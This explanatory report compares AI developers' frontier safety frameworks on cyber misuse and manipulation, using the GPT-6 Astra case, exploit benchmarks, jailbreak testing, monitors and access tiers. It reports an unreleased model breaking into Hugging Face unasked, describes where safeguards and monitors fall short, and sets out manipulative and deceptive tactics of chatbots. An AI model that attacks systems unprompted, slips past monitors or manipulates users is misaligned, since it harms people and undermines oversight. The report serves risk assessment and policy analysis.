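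The template treats every claim as either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggested that later versions assign each claim a probability. This would make a large difference, because if an argument depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

An inability argument works only while the model fails the tests. Once a model can do the tasks, as Astra's cyber rating implies it can, the developer needs a different argument. The developer can claim that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model will consistently behave well despite its abilities. Goemans and colleagues call the first a control argument and the second a trustworthiness argument.

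It is harder to show that safeguards will hold or that a model will behave well than to show that it lacks a dangerous capability. A model that fails easy tasks would probably fail at many harder attacks too. Safeguards that withstand fifty hired attackers may still fail against another attacker, who can keep trying for months after release. A well-behaved model may also help a criminal who disguises an attack as ordinary security work. Safety cases are therefore weakest for the most dangerous models, though a written argument is still easier to check than an unexplained decision.

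Google requires a safety case only when a model has reached a Critical level, so it cannot usually rely on inability.

### When similar models are already public

Under Google's framework, a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. Google may also protect a model's weights less strongly if comparable public models have weaker protection. Google does not list rivals' abilities among its reasons for releasing a model that poses a misalignment risk, which makes sense because one company's misaligned model does not make another's safer.

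The argument for the provision is that a company should judge a release by what the release itself changes. In the invented example, suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, so that 3% of attacks succeed. The yearly cost is then $300 million whether or not a second company releases its model. Holding the model back would protect nobody and deprive security teams of a useful tool. Koessler and colleagues also thought that, for dangers that existed before AI, a risk threshold should usually apply to the increase in risk that AI causes.

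The objection is that every company can reason this way. The first release adds $200 million a year in harm, but the second, third and fourth add almost nothing, so each of those later companies can justify weak safeguards. If the first company then fixes its model, criminals switch to one of the others and the harm continues. Each later release looks harmless on its own, but together they make the first company's mistake much harder to undo, and the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Koessler and colleagues warned of a similar problem if companies count the models they expect rivals to release, because each could be reckless on the assumption that the others will be. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) argued more broadly that society accepts the risk from all companies collectively.

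The provision also weakens Google's fixed baseline of a world without generative AI, because Google can instead compare a model with rivals' latest products when deciding whether to release it. That comparison becomes more lenient each time a rival releases something more dangerous. "Similarly capable" is a loose standard, since a model with the same test scores may be cheaper, easier to use or available to many more people.

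OpenAI has a stricter version. It may lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if it has rigorously confirmed that the rival's model is at a High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google's framework does not require it to tell the public or keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even OpenAI's version allows standards to fall, though, because its safeguards could be only slightly better than those of a careless company.

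Google concedes that some safeguards have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them. This is a good argument for a common minimum set by regulators, whom Koessler and colleagues considered the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Without one, the provision is most convincing when a rival's weights are already available to download, since nobody can take them back. Google's wording also covers rivals that host their own models, where the provision is much less convincing because the rival could soon improve its safeguards.

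## Cyber misuse: definitions, tests and results

Cyber misuse is the use of an AI model to attack computer systems, for example by breaking into them, stealing data or shutting them down. Frameworks cover only severe cases. OpenAI's Governance Framework defines the risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, either by making many more people able to carry them out or by making each attack much more damaging. Helping a small gang shut down a country's power stations meets this definition, but helping a teenager guess a classmate's password does not.

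Serious attacks often depend on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets someone do things its makers never intended. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. A flaw is a zero-day if nobody who could fix it knows about it, so even a careful owner has no fix to install. Attackers can still use a flaw after the makers publish a fix, because many owners are slow to install it. Makers of important software "harden" it by adding layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs several flaws to get through.

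### Uplift and autonomy

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by Shanghai AI Lab, draws on Google's earlier work to separate two forms of cyber risk. In uplift, a person runs the attack and the model helps with parts of it, such as understanding a flaw or writing code. In autonomy, a person chooses the goal and the model carries out the whole attack, from the first look at the target to the theft or damage.

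The difference between uplift and autonomy matters most for scale. If a gang of five can manage one break-in a week, a model that doubles their speed lets them manage two. A model that runs attacks itself could work on a hundred targets at once, and its computing budget would limit the gang more than the number of skilled people it could recruit. Uplift can become dangerous sooner, though, because a skilled person can correct the model's mistakes.

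An autonomous attack is still misuse if a criminal ordered it. A model might also attack a system without being told to, as an unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face during testing. That is misalignment, but it requires the same skills, so a cyber threshold can give warning of both.

### The threshold texts

The main documents describe a dangerous level of skill in very different terms.

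| Document | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
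| OpenAI, Governance Framework | Tier 1 | Match public resources, or give material help with known methods of attack |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework | Tier 2 | Give small organisations substantial uplift by doing what High describes |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework | Tier 3 | Do what Critical describes |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
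| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | None | No cyber threshold |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | None fixed | Each company sets its own levels |

OpenAI's levels describe abilities, so testers can test for them directly. The examples for Tier 1, the lowest tier, include coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice that helps attackers keep a campaign going for longer, so a model in this tier may already be useful to criminals.

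OpenAI's thresholds depend heavily on terms it does not quantify, such as "many" critical systems and "reasonably hardened" targets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, called the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also pointed out that a model might make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything, yet OpenAI's High threshold depends on automation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

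Google's single level has no such gap, because any kind of help counts if it adds enough expected harm. But it is less specific about what to test. Google has to estimate who would use the model, how many more attacks would succeed and what they would cost, and its text mentions neither zero-days nor hardened systems.

For a model at this level, Google recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It accepts that powerful states might want to steal such a model, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage, and thinks stronger protection would slow innovation too much. This argument is stronger for a model that mostly exploits known flaws, which software updates can fix, than for one that finds new flaws faster than people can repair them.

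Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. It uses "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, which may explain why it has no cyber threshold. Anthropic assesses cyber offence under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's law, which sorts models into tiers. This separation is in tension with Anthropic's advice to governments, which, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, named large-scale discovery of software flaws as one of four catastrophic risks that regulation should address.

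OpenAI's definition of cyber offence closely follows the one in the EU's Code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code with company frameworks and describes a structured process in which companies consider a model's capabilities and evidence from outside the model. The Code therefore governs how a company sets its cyber threshold, but the company chooses the level.

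### A model that finds flaws for defenders

Suppose the maker of a hospital records system gives a model the system's source code. Over a weekend, the model finds forty serious flaws, proves that six of them would let an outsider read patients' files, and writes a fix for each of the forty. The maker installs the fixes on Monday. A criminal with the same code and the same model could have found the same flaws just as quickly.

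OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model by its abilities, so the developer's good intentions do not affect the rating. A model that finds forty software flaws does not reach High on that basis alone, because this route to High requires it to automate exploitation as well as discovery. It may reach High if it also proves that six of the flaws can be exploited and attackers could use those six in a real operation. It would reach Critical only if it could find and exploit such flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

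Google would need to know how much more harm attackers could do with the same help. The European definition lists automated vulnerability discovery among the ways a model can increase the impact of attacks, so the search for vulnerabilities alone could be relevant in Europe. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would apply.

Defenders would lose an important tool if models were allowed to find flaws but never exploit them. A list of forty suspected flaws may contain thirty false alarms, and a working exploit is often the quickest way to show which flaws an engineer should fix first.

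The overlap between defensive and harmful cyber skills is already a practical problem. The Next Web reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their own code with its Fable 5 model, but acknowledges that many cyber skills are equally useful for harm.

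Shanghai AI Lab used this overlap in an experiment with two AI agents. One agent attacks a test system and reports how it got in. The other uses the report to find and repair the faulty code, and then the lab checks that the attack fails and the service still works. Both agents run on the same model. Developers cannot separate attack from repair with a threshold that measures skill, so they have to use safeguards, mainly controls on who can use which functions.

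### What each kind of test can show

Capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model searches a practice system for hidden text, are the easiest tests to run because a computer can mark the result. Each exercise isolates a skill, such as cryptography or attacking a website, so it is a fair measure of the help a person might get from the model. It is a weaker measure of the model's ability to attack autonomously, because the format reveals that a flaw exists and nobody is trying to stop the attack.

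Models have improved quickly at these exercises. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one set in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its own set because its models scored too high for the results to be informative. A model that fails these exercises is probably far from dangerous, but a high score now reveals little about how dangerous a model is.

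Exploit benchmarks use real flaws in real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several:

- ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the published fix, and earns credit for up to 16 steps between reaching the faulty code and taking control of the program.
- ExploitGym has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system. It gives no credit for partial progress, and a judge checks that the model used the intended flaw.
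- SEC-bench Pro has 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of browsers, and the model has to find them.

ExploitBench is a good measure of the danger after a fix is released, when an attacker can study the fix and attack computers that don't have it yet. It does not show whether a model can find new flaws, and V8 on its own is easier to attack than a complete browser. All such benchmarks are also subject to contamination, meaning the model may have read about the flaws during training. The marking can be wrong too. OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public marking program often could not establish which flaw a model had used, and added a second AI agent to check.

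Simulated networks test whether a model can combine its skills. Shanghai AI Lab's PACEbench has 32 environments. In 17 of them, the model attacks one computer with one known flaw. In seven, it faces several computers, and in most of these only some are vulnerable, so it has to work out where to attack. In five, it must break into one computer to reach another. In the last three, a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious traffic, protects the target. A simulated network can reveal weaknesses in planning that shorter exercises miss, but it usually lacks a security team that notices the intruder and responds.

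Expert assessment on real, hardened software comes closest to what OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. Specialists give the model a current product in a laboratory, ask it to break in, and check whether the result works. These tests are slow and cover few targets. Outsiders can rarely repeat them, because the company has to withhold the details until the software's makers have fixed the flaws. The specialists must also avoid giving hints, or they will measure uplift instead of autonomy.

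### What PACEbench showed in early 2026

Shanghai AI Lab published version 1.5 of its results in February 2026, using models available by the end of January. It gave each model five attempts at every environment and combined the results into an overall score between 0 and 1. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | One flaw | Several computers | Linked computers | Firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
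| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.190 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.161 |
| Grok-4 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.012 |

Most models did much worse when the network included harmless computers. They wasted effort investigating these and had trouble telling which services were vulnerable. Every model failed in the hardest environment, which combined three flaws across two connected networks. Claude and Gemini broke into the first computer but could not use it to reach the next, partly because they lost track of the overall goal. In capture-the-flag exercises, models tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, and rarely recovered from an error.

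The lab writes that no model got past a firewall in its tests, but its table lists one success in three for each of three models. The overall scores include those successes, and without them Claude's score would fall from 0.335 to about 0.27. The claim that AI agents could not defeat up-to-date defences was therefore uncertain even when the lab made it.

These results date from early 2026, and newer models have done better. By September, one model had completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' offensive cyber skills.

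### GPT-6 Astra

That model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was still unreleased. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment.

OpenAI took precautions before it had confirmed the rating. It moved higher-risk work into isolated environments, restricted network access, strengthened protections for Astra's weights, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new rules. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning for dangerous actions during training and testing. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical.

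Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even with the least reasoning time that OpenAI tested. This was the most striking score but also some of the weakest evidence, because Astra's training data probably described some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled another published flaw, and used that one to break in.

Astra's perfect score on old flaws might reflect memorization, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra took full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, while producing much less text. During the test, it also found and exploited two zero-days, which it could not have memorized because nobody had published them.

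OpenAI's security experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The attack could have run commands on the computer of any user who opened a web page containing it. In the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws and turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

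Irregular's tests gave a more mixed picture, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code (best of four tries) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through components like those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
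| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra's successes in FrontierCyber included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let a person with no account read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Astra completed nine scenarios, but its average success rate across attempts was only 59%. On ExploitGym, it solved 42.4% of the challenges, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

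Irregular's result does not contradict OpenAI's, because the targets and working conditions differed, but it shows how much the rating depended on judgement. The threshold refers to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, whereas OpenAI's experts reported on one browser and one operating system. A strict reader could say that Astra came very close to Critical but did not meet every part of the threshold.

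OpenAI was still right to apply the rating. A model that can break the current version of a hardened browser in under two days can probably break other important software, and testers will only ever examine a small sample. A premature rating needlessly restricts some users for a while, but if OpenAI had waited for ten more successful attacks, it would have been developing the model without the protections it needed.

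### Two routes to harm

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards had to cover two routes to severe harm. One is a malicious person using the model. OpenAI's scenarios include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the international financial system. OpenAI considers both small and well-resourced groups, and it looks at whole campaigns because a user can spread harmless-looking steps across several accounts and conversations.

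In the other route, the model carries out an attack that nobody asked for. Refusing criminals' requests does not prevent this. It can also happen inside the company before the model is released, which is why OpenAI paused some training that summer while it tightened its controls.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, then released it on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. Android Central reported that ordinary users could use it to review code for security problems but not to create exploits. A small group of testers received the advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted security work.

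OpenAI added a monitor to guard against unauthorised action. It reads the model's reasoning and actions during a task, and can pause or stop the task. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review the action and let the task continue. For businesses that connect to the model through their own software, the task stops.

The monitor works alongside the model, so a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI also cannot automatically pause some conversations that arrive as disconnected requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned false alarms could interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

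### How well the safeguards hold

OpenAI uses several layers of protection against misuse of Astra. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests. While the model is writing, other programs check its internal activity for patterns that suggest a dangerous answer, and can hold the text back until a second check is complete. A fast filter picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the reply. OpenAI can also restrict or close an account if its activity over time looks suspicious.

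The figure OpenAI published most prominently concerns only the first layer. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra had learned to do more than refuse known attacks.

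A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be safe enough by itself. If an attacker tried 20 such prompts at random, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and the other layers should catch many of them, but a company still needs to detect repeated attempts because it cannot rely on the model to refuse every time.

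The tests of the complete system are more reassuring. Four outside companies tried to defeat it and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. One part of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. Few criminals could afford a search on that scale, though many people working separately might find something that a single large search missed.

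Knowing how serious jailbreaks are is more useful than counting them. OpenAI first asks how many forbidden requests a jailbreak unlocks, then checks whether the model still performs well, since a jailbreak may also make its answers worse. A jailbreak that works on almost any request and leaves the model's skill intact is far more dangerous than one that unlocks a single poor answer.

Today, "no serious jailbreaks found" can mean different things at different companies. A shared scale would let outsiders compare companies and help companies decide how quickly to respond to a reported jailbreak. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Anthropic has published its own framework for judging cyber jailbreaks and invites researchers to submit any they find in Fable 5.

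### Tiered access for defenders

Daybreak Blue is meant to solve the hospital software maker's problem. The maker can apply on behalf of its security team, and once OpenAI has checked who the members are, they get functions that ordinary users do not. Each member must also turn on extra account security, because a criminal who stole an account would get the same functions.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create an exploit that proves a flaw is real with ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised practice attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra could complete all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. In a separate test of a broad range of advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even with Daybreak Blue.

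Such a programme works only if the right people get access. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used by thousands of companies may find it harder to prove their identity than a large bank would, and may need the help more. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations, but is expanding access in phases. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work on defences, at a time when AI-assisted attacks are increasing. Delaying access protects the public from misuse, but it also leaves flaws in place that defenders might have found.

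Vetting cannot rule out a dishonest employee or an approved firm that misuses its access. OpenAI therefore keeps monitoring members and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. This arrangement is better than a single rule for everyone, provided OpenAI's monitoring can tell a practice attack from a real one. The two may look identical until the model reaches a system the user has no permission to test.

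### When open-weight models catch up

All these safeguards depend on OpenAI running the model on its own computers, so the makers of open-weight models cannot rely on them.

The maker of an open-weight model could instead leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This makes the model harder to misuse than training it to refuse would, because the model never learns the material.

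This would probably only partly reduce the danger. Much of a model's ability to attack computers comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer could not remove without making the model worse at ordinary work. A determined user with access to the weights could also train the model on the missing material.

If open-weight models reach a given level of skill some months after the leading companies' models, a threshold at those companies mostly delays misuse. According to the critique of OpenAI's 2025 framework, cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that a company hosts, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could withdraw the model. That reasoning fails once a comparable model can be downloaded. Restricting the hosted model then prevents much less harm, and the case for giving defenders wider access becomes stronger.

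The value of the delay depends on how people use it. Suppose an open-weight model will match Astra's cyber skills in eight months. If software makers spend that time using Astra to find and fix the flaws such a model could exploit, attackers will have fewer to target when it is released. Most of those flaws will remain if OpenAI restricts Astra and few defenders get access.

A software fix helps only once it is installed. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital scanner or factory controller may run the same code for ten years, and its owner may be unable to change it. A delay of eight months does little to protect those machines unless someone also replaces them, disconnects them from the internet or adds other defences.

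A company can also use a threshold to warn outsiders. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra on 7 August, nearly four weeks before the release, and said it would work with government agencies to test the model. Governments and software makers could use such a warning to prepare for open-weight models with similar skills, whose release dates OpenAI does not control.

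## What counts as harmful manipulation

A framework that covers manipulation needs a way to tell harmful influence from the ordinary kind, since teachers, doctors and advertisers all try to change what people believe and do. Influence is harder to judge than a break-in at a hospital's computers, which is plainly wrong because the intruder had no permission to be there.

### Persuasion and its relatives

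Google's tests for manipulation build on definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) refined them. Suppose a chatbot is trying to sell Maria an extended warranty for her car.

- Persuasion is any influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. The whole sales pitch is persuasion, whether it is fair or not.
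- Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The chatbot shows Maria what repairs to her model of car usually cost.
- Manipulation exploits mental biases or misrepresents information in a way that weakens a person's reasoning. The chatbot keeps bringing up the night she broke down with her children in the car.
- Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. The chatbot invents a fault in her engine.
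- Coercion forces a choice by removing options or making a threat too serious to refuse. The chatbot threatens to disable her car.
- Nudging changes how the options appear without removing any. The order page already has a tick in the warranty box.

Akbulut and colleagues consider nudging distinct from manipulation, while El-Sayed and colleagues list default settings, a form of nudging, among the mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion. Philosophers also disagree about whether nudging is manipulative. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive than that 10% die. Some defenders of nudging argue that the surgeon has to phrase the figure somehow, so choosing the more encouraging version is not manipulative. Robert Noggle, who reviews the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), is unconvinced.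 He argues that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that this does not entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

Noggle also explains why nobody has found a definition that fits every case. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often because the target doesn't notice it. But people usually notice nagging and guilt trips. Others define it as trickery, which fits Iago's lies to Othello but leaves out nagging. Defining it as a kind of pressure includes nagging but leaves out tricks that put no pressure on anyone.

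Noggle proposes that manipulators get their targets to make a mistake, a view he calls the Mistake Account. The mistake may be a faulty belief or emotion, or weakness of will, which means giving in against one's better judgement. Critics question whether pressure works through weakness of will, and some think manipulation has typical features but no exact definition.

Akbulut and colleagues borrow Noggle's idea of a "faulty mental state". The idea fits the invented engine fault well, but it is less clear whether it fits a chatbot that asks Maria forty times until she gives in, since her beliefs about the warranty may be accurate throughout.

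Conversations also mix the categories. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good research on exercise and also shames a client about their body. A tester who had to give the whole conversation one label would miss either the sound evidence or the shaming, so it makes more sense to look for particular tactics.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

A process harm lies in influencing a person by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. An outcome harm is the damage that follows, such as an act of violence or a false belief that costs someone their savings.

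Manipulation and harmful outcomes can each occur without the other. A chatbot might give a parent excellent reasons to cook a nutritious meal, and the child might fall ill because of an allergy that neither the parent nor the chatbot knew about. Another chatbot might use made-up statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting, which would improve the smoker's health but subvert their judgement. Many philosophers hold that subverting someone's judgement counts against manipulation even when the result is good, though other considerations can outweigh it. Few would object, for example, if an interrogator manipulated a terrorist into revealing where a bomb was.

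Developers can observe what a model says before release, but the effects depend on the user. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Both measures are needed because frequent use of the tactics did not consistently predict success in their experiments.

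Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they have to look for small effects. Small harms can still add up. If a model led ten million people to waste $100 each, the total loss would be $1 billion.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The version of the ban that El-Sayed and colleagues quote also requires the technique to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, which is a process harm. Akbulut and colleagues describe EU law as defining manipulation mainly by its outcome because of the significant harm requirement, but that requirement is only part of the test.

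### Four cases

Suppose a chatbot tells voters only true things about a tax proposal but leaves out every argument against it. It gives real evidence, as a rational persuader would, but El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking in their list of mechanisms. The best test is whether voters know what the chatbot is for, since Akbulut and colleagues expect a rational persuader to be open about its goals. Voters can treat a chatbot with a party's logo like a campaign leaflet and look elsewhere for the other side. But presenting it as a neutral guide implies that its evidence is complete, which makes it manipulative even though every sentence is true. Outcome harm is hard to establish in both cases, because people disagree about which vote would be a mistake.

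A companion app that flatters its users may manipulate them without anyone having planned it. Its developer might train it only to make conversations last longer, and the training might favour replies that call users brilliant or claim to miss them. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition covers this case, because it depends on how the app's messages are likely to affect a user's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberate, so it is unclear whether their description covers it. Noggle sets out several possible answers, including dropping the requirement of intent, saying that software manipulates only in a looser sense, and holding designers responsible if they took too little care over how their product influences people.

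Flattery becomes manipulative when it gives users a false idea of their talents or of the app's affection for them, or when it keeps them talking after they had decided to go to bed. Praise for good work is not manipulative. On Noggle's account, the user who stays up talking makes a mistake of will, even if they believe nothing false. The harm may be only a tired morning, but it can be far greater. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that had reportedly encouraged him.

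Using fear does not automatically make a health campaign manipulative. Noggle notes in a survey that graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when people learn nothing new from them. In an earlier paper, Noggle argued that an emotion is faulty if it is not appropriate to the situation. A heavy smoker has good reason to fear lung cancer. But if a campaign announces that a food doubles the risk of a rare disease, when the risk has risen from one in a million to two in a million, the claim is true but the fear is out of proportion. An AI system could worsen this by identifying anxious people and sending them the most alarming version. This would be a process harm even if everyone ate better as a result, though it would be far too mild for a framework that covers only severe harm.

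A model that wins arguments with invented facts is the clearest case of process harm, because nobody can properly weigh evidence that doesn't exist. But Akbulut and colleagues reserve the word "deception" for deliberately causing false beliefs, and language models also state falsehoods by mistake. To help distinguish deception from error, a tester could check which side the falsehoods favour. Accidental ones should sometimes weaken the model's argument, so if nearly all of them strengthen it, they are probably not just accidents.

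The model's conclusion may even be true. If the model cites a non-existent study to convince someone that smoking is dangerous, the person gains a true belief for a bad reason. There is no outcome harm yet, but the person may abandon the belief after discovering that the study doesn't exist.

### How the frameworks define it

The main texts differ over whether honest persuasion counts, and over who the victims must be.

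| Document | What it covers | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2023) | Convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them | Four, from Low to Critical |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Manipulative ability that could cause severe harm in high-stakes contexts | One, exploratory |
| European Commission, Code of Practice | Strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Each company sets its own |
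| OpenAI, Governance Framework (2026) | Strategic distortion of behaviour, such as influence operations and election interference | None described |

OpenAI's first framework measured persuasion of every kind, including honest argument. According to the copy in AGORA, a model rated Low was about as persuasive as a poor article. A Medium model matched an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with a typical stranger. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their "natural interest", which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets. OpenAI was concerned partly because strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, and a model could supply it almost for free.

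Only the Critical level requires that people act against their own interests, and "natural interest" is a vague standard. A person who gives a kidney to a stranger acts against their interests in one sense, but may have excellent reasons.

Google's definition combines process and outcome. It requires manipulative ability, so a model that changed millions of minds by honest argument would not reach Google's level. The model must also be able to change both beliefs and behaviour, systematically and substantially, and this must add expected harm on a severe scale. Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by "threat actors", so a companion app that nobody designed to manipulate fits the definition poorly even if it does great damage.

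The European Commission's Code lists persuasion as one of the means of manipulation, alongside deception and personalised targeting. It also requires "strategic distortion"; otherwise, honest campaigning would count. The Code covers high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so a model that persuaded one finance minister to adopt a ruinous policy could qualify. It gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect, which makes it better suited to companion apps and to political chatbots falsely presented as neutral. It also treats a model's tendency to manipulate as a source of risk, so a company has to consider what its model does unprompted.

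*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported complaints from some Members of the European Parliament that the draft Code had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The final version made it compulsory to assess harmful manipulation.

That requirement helps explain why OpenAI's documents cover manipulation again in 2026. OpenAI's Governance Framework uses the phrase "strategic distortion" from the Code, but its examples are all organised campaigns to influence the public. It does not mention personalised targeting or powerful individuals. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but not yet from manipulation. The section on manipulation refers to "this risk tier" without describing one. The document is a public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the Code, so the full version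 may contain more.

OpenAI's Governance Framework lists manipulation, while its Preparedness Framework leaves it out. The two are consistent because the Governance Framework covers much smaller harms. A company could reasonably believe that manipulation might reach the Governance Framework's threshold but not the Preparedness Framework's.

### The dispute over leaving persuasion out

OpenAI's argument for removing persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 has three premises:

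1. The framework should cover only risks that meet its criteria for severe harm.
2. Persuasion does not meet those criteria.
3. Other measures, especially monitoring after release, deal with persuasion better than tests before release.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the first premise. He thinks a company that prepares only for harms it can name and measure in advance will miss the ones it did not foresee. OpenAI could reply that without criteria it would have to track everything. But the criteria do not explain why OpenAI also left persuasion out of its research categories. To justify that, OpenAI needed to show that persuasion lacked even the potential to contribute to severe harm.

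On the second premise, Mowshowitz could find only one criterion that might exclude persuasion, the requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts part of the reasoning behind it, since a framework has less need to cover harm that people can repair after it starts. But he objects that people may not want to repair this harm, because the model has persuaded them not to. A model at the old Critical level could also convince its users that it was not dangerous.

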